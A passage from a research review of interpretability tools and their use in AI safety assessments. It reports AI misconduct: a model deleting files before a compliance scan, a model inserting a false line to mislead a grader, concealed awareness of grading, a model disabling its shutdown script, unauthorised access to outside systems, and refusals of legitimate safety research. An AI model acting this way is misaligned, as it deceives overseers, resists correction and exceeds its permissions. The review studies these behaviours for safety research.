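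### The release of May 2025

Anthropic published its papers on circuit tracing in March 2025 without code for building the graphs. The code followed on 29 May, with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the circuit-tracer library in the Anthropic Fellows programme, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey from the original team. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web interface.

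With these tools, users could build a graph for a prompt, label and group its features in a browser, and adjust features to see how the output changed. Anthropic had already tried them on multi-step reasoning and on prompts in several languages, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one example that Hanna and colleagues later published, Gemma completed the Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays" with "baloncesto" (basketball). When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values, the model continued in English.

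The transcoders for Gemma came from Gemma Scope, so the first public graphs depended on a suite that consisted mostly of SAEs.

An earlier library, feature-circuits, could connect SAE features into circuits, but users had to prepare a dataset and choose a measure of the model's performance. With circuit-tracer, they need only a single prompt. Hanna and colleagues also reduced the library's memory use to about that of the model alone by leaving the transcoders' decoders on disk and loading them only when necessary. Gemma 2 2B fits on the free chips in Google's Colab service, and the library works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work.

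Neuronpedia users could type a prompt and get a graph a few seconds later, without writing code or running the model on their own hardware. At first this worked only for Gemma 2 2B. By 13 June, 15 days after the release, users had built almost 5,000 graphs (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, also invited researchers to upload graphs from other software. Goodfire uploaded one for GPT-2, and EleutherAI one for a small four-layer model.

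Lindsey and colleagues reported that users had built over 7,000 graphs by early August. This count and the earlier one suggest that interest dropped quickly. Users built more than 300 graphs a day in the first two weeks and about 40 a day in the next eight. Some users may have switched to running the library on their own computers, and Neuronpedia doesn't count those graphs. The totals are also a poor guide to the number of users, since one person testing ten versions of a prompt produces ten graphs. Neuronpedia's updates of November 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 contain no newer total.

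### From two models to many

The August count was part of the five organisations' joint replications. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes how four of the teams divided the work of training and testing eleven types of transcoder. They also released a two-part video course on reading attribution graphs.

At the same time, the circuit-tracer library began to support cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), and Hanna and Piotrowski published CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia also added graphs for Qwen3-4B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, but limited prompts to 64 tokens, which is far too short for most of that reasoning.

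Two of the partners had written their own software. EleutherAI had published Attribute, a separate library for building graphs, and clt-training, a library for training CLTs with few chips. Goodfire had built an internal version, which it used for its GPT-2 study. Several teams could therefore build the graphs without Anthropic's code, though they had developed that ability by working closely with Anthropic.

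In November 2025, Neuronpedia began letting users build a graph for the same Gemma prompt with either per-layer transcoders (PLTs) or cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. This made it easier to notice when the two gave different explanations, as they had for the MIT licence.

The largest addition came on 19 December 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, which it described as the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, list its contents for Gemma 3, which comes in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters:

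- SAEs at three places in every layer, for all five sizes
- PLTs for every layer, with and without skip connections, for all five sizes
- crosscoders for all five sizes, which are SAEs that cover several layers at once, in this case four
- CLTs for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter sizes only

Each has one version for the base model and another for the model trained to follow instructions. McDougall and colleagues wanted to help researchers study circuits in more capable models, which they say could help explain behaviours such as jailbreaks and misleading written reasoning. Transcoders are a main component of the new suite, whereas the first Gemma Scope had one set of them.

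A month later, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that circuit-tracer could work with any language model in Transformers, the most widely used open-source library for such models. Users only had to write a short file specifying where the software could find the model's parts, though they still needed transcoders for it. Neuronpedia used the new version to offer graphs for Gemma 3.

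In April 2026, Lin and colleagues added OpenMOSS's graphs with attention for Qwen3-1.7B. The same update added circuit-tracer support for the transcoders that Meta's researchers had trained to detect wrong reasoning steps. Zheng Zhao, who had worked on the Meta study, helped write the code.

The PyPI version of the library credited to Hanna and colleagues lists PLTs for models up to Gemma 3 27B and a CLT for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a much larger model than those in most CLT studies. The page gives no download figures. This package comes from a separate copy of the code, so its downloads would cover only some of the library's users.

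Neuronpedia has given circuit tracing less attention since then. None of the five posts on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, from May to October 2026 has circuit tracing in its title or subtitle, while two announce more SAEs. The feature still works, and *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) lists it among the services that run on the site's new software.

### The two families on the same measures

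In late November 2026, Neuronpedia listed 37 releases on its home page. Judging by their titles, 22 are sets of SAEs, four are transcoders or circuit-tracing tools, and Gemma Scope 2 contains both. The other ten use different methods.

| Measure | SAEs | Transcoders and attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Releases on Neuronpedia | 22, plus Gemma Scope 2 | 4, plus Gemma Scope 2 |
| Named groups or individuals behind them | 12 | 4 |
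| Largest model on Neuronpedia | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Recent models covered | Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 | Gemma 3, Qwen3, gpt-oss |
| Training libraries | SAELens, dictionary-learning, sparsify | clt-training and CLT-Forge, for CLTs |
| Libraries for building graphs | feature-circuits | circuit-tracer, Attribute |

The list probably overrepresents SAEs, because Decode Research runs both Neuronpedia and SAELens, and David Chanin, who develops SAELens, released five of the 22 SAE sets. The list also counts a suite for ten models as one release and leaves out work published elsewhere, such as Meta's transcoders.

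SAEs also had a head start of more than a year, but this explains only part of the gap, because at least six of the SAE releases cover models that came out after circuit-tracer. Since then, Neuronpedia has added three releases that cover only transcoders or circuit tracing, two of them from Hanna and Piotrowski.

SAE and transcoder releases differ most clearly in who trains them. Large organisations such as Google DeepMind and OpenMOSS have published both. Several of the SAE sets, however, come from individual researchers who chose a new model and trained SAEs for it, which few individuals have done with transcoders.

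Published studies show a similar gap. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues wrote that much work used trained dictionaries but little connected features into circuits. In 2026, Draye and colleagues described applications of CLTs as limited and named only two, Goodfire's GPT-2 study and the one on multilingual representations. Both teams were introducing software meant to fix the shortage, so they had some reason to emphasise it. Draye and colleagues also counted only CLTs. In work with PLTs and in later studies, outside groups have used transcoder graphs to find errors in reasoning, explain what probes respond to, and study how a model interprets images, though there are still few such applications compared with the work on SAEs.

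There is little evidence that either has been used commercially. The clearest case for SAEs is Goodfire's interface for steering Llama, and the company announced no customer numbers before retiring it. Lin describes "production" work that includes circuit tracing, but means running Neuronpedia, a research site. AI companies' use of these methods to assess their own models is a separate matter because it leaves different records.

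### Why fewer people train transcoders

The cost of training is one possible explanation, and it fits CLTs well. Gemma Scope 2 is a good test because the same team trained every kind of dictionary on the same family of models. The team trained SAEs and PLTs for all five model sizes, but CLTs for only the two smallest. McDougall and colleagues say that dictionaries covering several layers were still much more costly to train even after they had made the computation more efficient. To reduce the cost, they started from trained single-layer dictionaries. Draye and colleagues say that companies such as Anthropic have not released their training code, so academic groups had to write their own.

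PLTs are also rare, and the compute needed to train CLTs can't explain why. A PLT has the same parts as an SAE, so training one of the same size should take about as much compute. Alibaba trained SAEs for every layer of seven models, so it presumably had enough compute to train PLTs.

One SAE at one layer is enough to steer a model or search for a concept, whereas an attribution graph needs a transcoder for every MLP. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B covers one of the model's 80 layers, but a complete graph for that model would require training transcoders for all 80. This would explain why individuals keep publishing SAEs for new models but rarely publish transcoders.

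Another explanation is Neuronpedia's web page, which lets people build graphs without their own hardware. It probably accounts for the fast start in June 2025, and it also brought in people from other fields. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences, wrote a program that applies a technique from systems biology to attribution graphs, looking for small recurring patterns of connections. His program can load any graph in Neuronpedia's format, so he didn't have to train transcoders. The study on probe prompting also used Neuronpedia's graphs and scores.

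The web page doesn't account for transcoders lagging behind SAEs, because Neuronpedia also hosts SAEs and lets users search their features and steer models with them without their own hardware. The page did let people use transcoders without training them, so a method can have many users even if very few people train the transcoders.

Hanna and colleagues left transcoder training out of circuit-tracer because it needs a lot of computing power and other libraries already supported it. Users therefore depend on transcoders that already exist, so for most of 2025, people who wanted to trace circuits worked with Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B or a Qwen3 model.

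After the January 2026 update, circuit-tracer could handle almost any open model, so the software was much less of an obstacle for users. Yet by November, Neuronpedia listed SAEs but no transcoders for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. This suggests that the supply of transcoders now limits use more than the software does, although ten months is a short time and someone may have published transcoders for these models elsewhere.

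Well-funded groups can train their own transcoders. Meta's researchers did so for Llama 3.1 8B, and a ByteDance-led group trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Qwen3-8B. Anyone sharing a new set through circuit-tracer must also find and upload the texts that activate each feature most strongly, because users need them to label a graph.

Lower demand for transcoders may matter as much as any of these obstacles. Alibaba's team wanted features for steering, comparing benchmarks, sorting and generating training data, and use in training itself. None of these tasks requires knowing how one feature causes another. If most people who want features want them for tasks like these, SAEs would remain more common even without those obstacles.

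### Circuit tracing without transcoders

Circuit tracing has spread further than a count of published transcoders would show, because researchers can trace which internal parts of a model produced a particular output without using transcoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own MLP neurons were as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features. They used this finding to build a procedure for tracing circuits through neurons without training a dictionary. Anthropic went back to SAEs for the graphs in its work on attention.

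Neuronpedia accepts graphs from any method, provided the file follows a format based on Anthropic's. In November 2026, it added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Using neurons removes the need for transcoders, which are in short supply, although Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that neurons are worse at representing some specific concepts.

The number of graphs, on the other hand, probably overstates how many people have done circuit tracing in full. Building a graph on Neuronpedia takes a few seconds and is only the first step. Neuronpedia's graph page did not let users test a graph by changing its features until August 2025, when they had already built most or all of the 7,000 graphs.

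## Documented use in safety assessments of released models

When an AI company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a long report on how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's cards describe in some detail what interpretability tools have contributed to these assessments. Its researchers have used SAE features in several assessments since September 2025. They also used attribution graphs in two investigations of Claude Opus 4.6, but built them without transcoders.

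A mention in a model's card can mean anything from researchers looking at a few features out of curiosity to the company holding back a model because of them. To compare the cases, we need to know how the company used each finding.

### From a hypothesis to a decision

A scale with four steps covers most of the possibilities:

1. Hypothesis: a tool suggests an explanation for something the model does.
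2. Confirmation: a different method supports the explanation.
3. Change: the company changes the model's training or an evaluation because of the finding.
4. Decision or monitoring: the company formally weighs the finding when it decides whether to release the model, or it runs the tool routinely to watch for problems.

If a feature for flattery is active whenever a model praises a bad essay, researchers have a hypothesis. They confirm it if they find that the training data rewarded flattery. Removing the examples that did so would count as a change, and using the feature to scan every new training run would count as monitoring. A company can start monitoring before it has confirmed anything, so a high place on the scale means that the company relied heavily on a tool, not that the tool was accurate.

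### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Safety tests often put a model in an invented situation where it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence before an audit. A model that recognises the test may behave well for that reason alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, often wrote that it suspected a test, a tendency known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers tried to find out how much of the model's good behaviour depended on this awareness.

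The researchers first trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On the misconduct tests, some of the features that had grown most between the two versions represented fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. For one set of tests, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the features could not have been reacting to the model's own remarks about a test.

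They then suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations, one at a time. Ten were SAE features and four were contrast vectors. A contrast vector is the difference between the activations that two prompts produce:

v = x(first prompt) − x(second prompt)

In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the second as an AI having a conversation with a user. Subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on the other gives a contrast vector, with much of what the prompts share removed. Unlike an SAE, a contrast vector needs no training, only a pair of prompts. Researchers can suppress a direction from either method by steering the activations away from it at every token.

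| Test | Model wrote that it suspected a test | Misconduct, normal model | Misconduct, most effective suppression | Misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In one scenario, the model played an assistant that had been leaking company material to students and could delete the files before a compliance scan. It normally refused to delete them. When the researchers suppressed the contrast vector for testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

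Most of the 14 directions gave between 1% and 5%, or nothing, so the peak of 8–9% exaggerates the typical effect. Chance is unlikely to explain the effect, because suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength never led to misconduct. It is harder to rule out that some directions also carried information about ethics, or that steering made the model reason less carefully. In the example with the deleted files, the model didn't discuss the deletion, which is unusual for this kind of misbehaviour.

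The researchers already knew from the model's own remarks which concept to look for, and they could suppress it with contrast vectors, so the basic result did not depend on SAEs. The SAE added evidence that related features had grown during training. It also supplied one of the two directions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour in longer, automated tests. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

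The investigation used no attribution graphs. The researchers didn't know how evaluation awareness affected the model's behaviour and suggested that circuit-finding methods might explain this in future.

### Repeating the test on later models

Anthropic ran similar tests on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the work on Sonnet 4.5 changed how it evaluates models. The work may also have changed training, but this is less clear. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of online notes, summarises the Opus 4.5 card. According to this summary, Anthropic removed parts of that model's training process that accidentally encouraged reasoning about tests, and did not train it on prompts resembling the misconduct scenarios. Hua mentions no link between these decisions and the SAE results, and Anthropic could have made them based on the earlier model's written remarks alone.

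Suppressing SAE features and contrast vectors in Opus 4.5 again made it mention tests less often, but had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua wanted Anthropic to reduce these mentions further, perhaps to zero, by steering at several layers instead of one. A commenter replied that a model could stop mentioning tests and still be influenced by a suspicion that it was being tested.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used only contrast vectors for this test, with a version for every layer. One of these vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero. The model might therefore be somewhat easier to misuse in practice than in tests. But it may also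 recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would do the same in real conversations.

Evaluation awareness had become a practical problem by then. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

The researchers also checked whether Opus 4.6 was hiding its knowledge of biology. They suppressed the model's evaluation awareness and its tendency to refuse while it answered two sets of biology questions, and its accuracy hardly changed. Anthropic cited this result in its assessment of sandbagging. It added that these were not the dangerous-capability tests that its safety policy requires, so the result affected the release at most indirectly.

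### Two attribution graphs for Claude Opus 4.6

The attribution graphs for Opus 4.6 used crosscoders, which are SAEs that cover several layers at once, and followed the method from Anthropic's work on attention. The safety assessment of this commercial model therefore traced answers back through features without the transcoders that researchers first used for such tracing.

One attribution graph covered a case in which the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a maths problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. SAE features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers asked whether the model was lying.

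The graph suggested a more innocent explanation. While reading the question, the model had already computed an answer, represented by a feature for numbers ending in 91. The tool's result activated a feature for numbers ending in 92. When the model generated its reply, attention heads drew on both features, but the earlier answer had more influence. A list of active features could have shown that both numbers were present, but not which one led to the reply.

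After the model wrote "491", features for deception and deliberate errors became active. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" They concluded that the model had not planned to deceive but recognised afterwards that its report was misleading.

They checked this with a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. Anthropic called it an activation oracle in the system card, but it appears to be the natural language autoencoder (NLA) that its researchers presented three months later. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same case but gives a different order. In the paper, the NLA suggested that the model had used an earlier answer and the graph confirmed it, while in the card the graph came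 first. Two methods supported the explanation in both accounts, so the case reached confirmation. The order affects how much credit the graph deserves, because if the NLA came first, researchers could have had the main idea without the graph.

The other graph concerned "answer thrashing", in which the model switched back and forth between two answers during training. In one transcript, it repeatedly calculated a triangle's area as 24 square centimetres but then wrote 48. It said its fingers were possessed and finally answered 48. Training had wrongly rewarded 48 as the correct answer, which the researchers knew was the likely cause.

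In the graph, "48" traced back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. A written description of the activations at one token in the problem also gave 48 as the standard answer. Both results suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which competed with its calculation. This is good confirmation, but the incorrect reward had already made the explanation likely.

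Anthropic discussed the behaviour in its assessment of model welfare, which considers whether a model might have experiences that matter morally. Anthropic found SAE features for panic and frustration active in some of these episodes. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress, so its activation is weak evidence of distress.

### Answers in the wrong language

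Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to someone drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room.

A feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before the word "vodka", which might otherwise seem to explain the Russian reply. The NLA's description of "next" also mentioned Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then looked at five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote anything in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

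At another word, the NLA described the message as broken English that was "likely translated from Russian". An SAE feature for Russia could show that the concept was active, but not that the message had been translated. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that someone had forgotten to translate. A model trained on such examples would learn to detect small signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found such examples.

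The NLA contributed the most here, by suggesting an explanation the researchers could check. The SAE feature supported one detail, and changing a word in the prompt ruled out the simplest alternative. The researchers didn't use an attribution graph. Inspecting the data mattered because NLA outputs often contain made-up details. On the carrot couplet, for example, the output described text that wasn't in the prompt.

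Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, credits the tool with helping to find the training data that caused the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues more cautiously describe the data as supporting their hypothesis. Their case study ends with the discovery and includes no experiment in which they trained the model without the faulty examples. Anthropic would have had good reason to remove those examples, but the case study does not document their removal.

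### SAE features as monitors of training

The most developed use of SAEs was monitoring. In a June 2026 research update, Der and colleagues described how Anthropic typically uses SAE features to study its models. Its researchers start with a transcript of worrying behaviour, find the important features in it, and use these to scan other transcripts or build attribution graphs. Reading the features by hand is unwieldy because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of which only reflect syntax.

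For Opus 4.6, the researchers automated part of this. A program found features for a list of concepts, including deception, distress and evaluation awareness, by comparing texts with and without each concept. They then tracked these features in a fraction of the transcripts from post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Claude filtered the flagged transcripts for notable or concerning cases.

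One group of evaluation-awareness features was justifiably active in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. In these transcripts, the researchers found several kinds of exercise that made the model suspicious. In one, an earlier part of the conversation had become implausibly emotional. In others, the model had to use a database that nobody had set up, or prove a false theorem. But in most of these cases the model also wrote down its suspicion, so an ordinary text search might have found them too.

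*Section 4b*, from a set of unofficial notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a similar system for that later model. The notes list reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers) among the concepts the system monitored.

The two uses count as monitoring, although they covered samples of training transcripts rather than conversations with users. One reason to use SAEs for this is that they need less compute than NLAs. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens to describe one activation, which Anthropic considers impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. An SAE only has to multiply the activation by its encoder's weights.

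One of the smaller uses in the Opus 4.6 assessment was to examine a refusal to help with AI safety research. The model refused 14% of a set of reasonable requests for such help, down from around 60% for earlier models. In one refusal, the stated reason was that making tests more realistic would undermine safety evaluations. This made so little sense that the researchers wondered if it was a cover story. However, features for harmful and deceptive requests were active as the model processed the prompt, and the NLA's descriptions were similar. Both tools therefore supported the simpler explanation that the model had mistaken the request for a harmful one. This finding can't explain why refusals had fallen, because it comes from a refusal that remained.

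During post-training, SAE features related to science-fiction AIs became less active on the misconduct tests, while features for factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty. These changes were consistent with what the training was meant to do, but conclusions drawn from them about its effects remained hypotheses.

In another case, the NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised a fictional scenario from an earlier Anthropic paper, even when the model's answer didn't mention the scenario. The descriptions often referred to December 2024, the month the paper came out. Here, the NLA was the only evidence that the model had recognised the scenario.

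### Later Claude models and the decision to release

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again relied on an SAE trained on one layer. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same unofficial notes, the researchers used gradients to estimate which features affected the model's behaviour. This estimate is part of the calculation behind an attribution graph, but it can be made without building one. Anthropic also used emotion probes in its welfare assessment.

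The best-known example comes from the NLA. In a training task, Mythos Preview had to write code without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line that read "No_macro_used=True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA described the line as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task, though the model never wrote this. The explanation is plausible because the line was false, but the model could also have added it carelessly. A separate experiment with Opus 4.6 showed that editing an NLA's description of a reward could change the model's answers. That result supports the method in general more than this particular explanation, which remains a hypothesis.

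Later assessments also used interpretability, but Anthropic's summaries often omit which tool was used. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware of breaking rules when it took reckless actions for a user. According to a summary of the card on the blog of the company Digital Applied (2026), the model had hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding tasks where cheating the grader was a high risk, and it almost never mentioned this. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

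Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low for its latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. For this assessment, it drew on interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts and outside testing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

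This comes closest to weighing interpretability in a release decision, but without a named tool or finding, it can't be credited to SAEs, graphs or NLAs. It is also hard to tell how much any one piece of evidence mattered. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic presented its case on alignment risk as a list of changes to an earlier argument. The model's greater abilities had weakened two of the main claims, but Anthropic thought its conclusions had more support than they needed. If so, it would probably have reached the same conclusions without the interpretability results.

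For Opus 4.6, several teams at Anthropic wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, another team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy decided which safeguards the model required. On the risk of autonomous AI research, they relied mainly on impressions of the model's abilities and a survey of employees. Anthropic also reported that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour had affected its assessment of whether to deploy the model. Attribution graphs helped to explain two odd behaviours, but neither behaviour prevented the release.

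### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's clearest use of SAEs for safety is a 2025 study of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations too. The researchers used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after this kind of training. One feature that had become more active also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

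Adding the feature's direction to the original model made it misbehave, and steering the retrained model away from it reduced the misbehaviour. The feature also distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, and in some cases it became more active before tests of the model's answers showed a problem. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

The researchers confirmed the explanation by deliberately creating the problem and reversing it, so it is better tested than most of the explanations for Opus 4.6. OpenAI suggested that such features could provide an early warning during training, but this proposal doesn't document their use as a monitor.

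Google DeepMind's documented use of interpretability in a product involves linear probes. In early 2026, its researchers reported that their work on probes had informed the deployment of misuse detectors in user-facing versions of Gemini. These detectors are monitors rather than safety assessments, but they use the same simple kind of classifier that had outperformed SAEs in the company's test on harmful requests.

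### Investigating real incidents

In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model might have reached the internet. The search missed one set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while collecting material for the evaluation organisation METR. That set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

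All four incidents were therefore found by searching transcripts, not by using a feature or an attribution graph. SAE monitors like those for Opus 4.6 might not have caught them, because those monitors covered training samples, while the search covered cybersecurity tests. Even a better detector would have missed the fourth incident if nobody had run it on the right transcripts. Interpretability could be more useful afterwards, for working out why a model acted as it did.

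### The cases by tool and step

The table shows the highest step that each finding or monitor reached. It leaves out Google DeepMind's probes and any findings that Anthropic summarizes without naming a tool.

| Case | Tools that contributed | Highest step |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in features during Opus 4.6's training | SAE | Hypothesis |
| Opus 4.6's recognition of a fictional scenario | NLA | Hypothesis |
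| Mythos Preview's false line about macros | NLA | Hypothesis |
| Opus 4.6's misreported tool result | SAE, NLA, attribution graph | Confirmation |
| Cause of Opus 4.6's answer thrashing | NLA, attribution graph | Confirmation |
| Opus 4.6's answers in the wrong language | SAE, NLA | Confirmation |
| Opus 4.6's refusals to help with safety research | SAE, NLA | Confirmation |
| OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment | SAE | Confirmation |
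| Tests with evaluation awareness suppressed | SAE, contrast vectors | Change |
| Monitoring of Opus 4.6's training | SAE | Monitoring |
| Monitoring of Mythos Preview's training | SAE | Monitoring |

SAEs contributed to eight of the 11 cases, NLAs to six, attribution graphs to two and contrast vectors to one. No case involved a transcoder. Only SAEs were used for monitoring. Attribution graphs were not used beyond the confirmation stage, although in the case of the misreported tool result, a graph corrected a suspicion based on SAE features.

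Seven of the 11 cases come from the assessment of one model, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic described in unusual detail. Anthropic also published a paper on NLAs that returned to some of those cases. Another company could use SAEs or transcoders just as much and publish nothing. Companies also have little reason to describe investigations that led nowhere, so the cases can't show how often a tool fails. Unlike Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the card for Opus 4.6 gives no estimate of how often its graphs were useful.

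Even from a detailed case, readers can rarely tell what the company would have done without the tool. For the answers in the wrong language, Anthropic could show this by reporting when it removed the faulty examples, whether the problem then stopped, and whether anyone was about to find the examples another way.

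## Research teams' stated priorities and the tools they moved to

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain a whole model in terms of its parts. DeepMind's team published its reasons in December 2025, and Anthropic's did so in December 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic introduced two tools that turn a model's activations into words, and the company Goodfire argued that researchers could study a model's own neurons instead of transcoders.

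Such statements are good evidence of what a team plans to work on, but weaker evidence that its old methods failed. Teams want their changes of direction to look right and their new tools to be used. The two teams' views are also not independent. DeepMind's post uses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example of useful research. Several Anthropic researchers gave feedback on the post, including Jack Lindsey, who wrote Anthropic's statement a year later.

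### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that DeepMind's interpretability team had given up the goal of reverse-engineering networks completely and would instead pick problems it thought mattered for making very capable AI safe. The team was disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour it now cared about, which involves large models, complicated environments and long chains of thought.

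Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had co-written the 2024 paper on transcoders with Dunefsky and Chlenski. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

The team's main regret concerned SAEs, on which it had spent much of 2024. It had judged its progress by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. But nobody could say how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, so the team learned little from better scores and more from practical tests like the one on harmful requests. Nanda and colleagues now recommend giving every project a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models whose result would change the researchers' view of their progress towards their real goal. One example is finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.

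They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one of their studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and would be shut down if it asked for the next one too early. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers explained this behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt, without examining its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown came first. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

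The post contains much less criticism of transcoders, and even recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has trained CLTs and can build graphs easily. Eighteen days later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, with transcoders for every layer of five models. McDougall and Conmy, who co-wrote the post, also worked on that release. It must have taken months to prepare, so it partly reflects older priorities, but the team evidently still thought transcoders were worth sharing.

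One commenter objected that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely came with a plan for how they would be useful. Nanda and colleagues had anticipated this objection and thought it might be true. They reported that their team disagreed about it, and said that some of the field should continue with basic science. But they claimed that curiosity-driven work already attracts more researchers than its value justifies, so an additional researcher should do something more practical.

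### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained Anthropic's change of priorities. For years, the team had mainly tried to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour, which is what transcoders and attribution graphs are for. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research that would help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies what Lindsey calls model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

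One reason is that the usual way of watching for misbehaviour may be getting less reliable. Companies read what a model writes, including its chain of thought, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its predecessors. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will increasingly need monitors that read activations.

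Another reason is that Claude models have caused real incidents, such as the unauthorised access to other organisations' systems described earlier, and Anthropic has to find out why and explain it to the public. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also needs interpretability to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models.

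Lindsey also acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has been easier, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Anthropic's page about the team likewise presents the mapping of mechanisms as the team's early work. It highlights three studies, none of them mainly about circuits. But the older methods were still in use in 2026. Anthropic's researchers were using the links between CLT features to decide which feature to steer, and Der and colleagues were developing a new kind of SAE for graphs of long conversations.

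### Turning an activation into a paragraph

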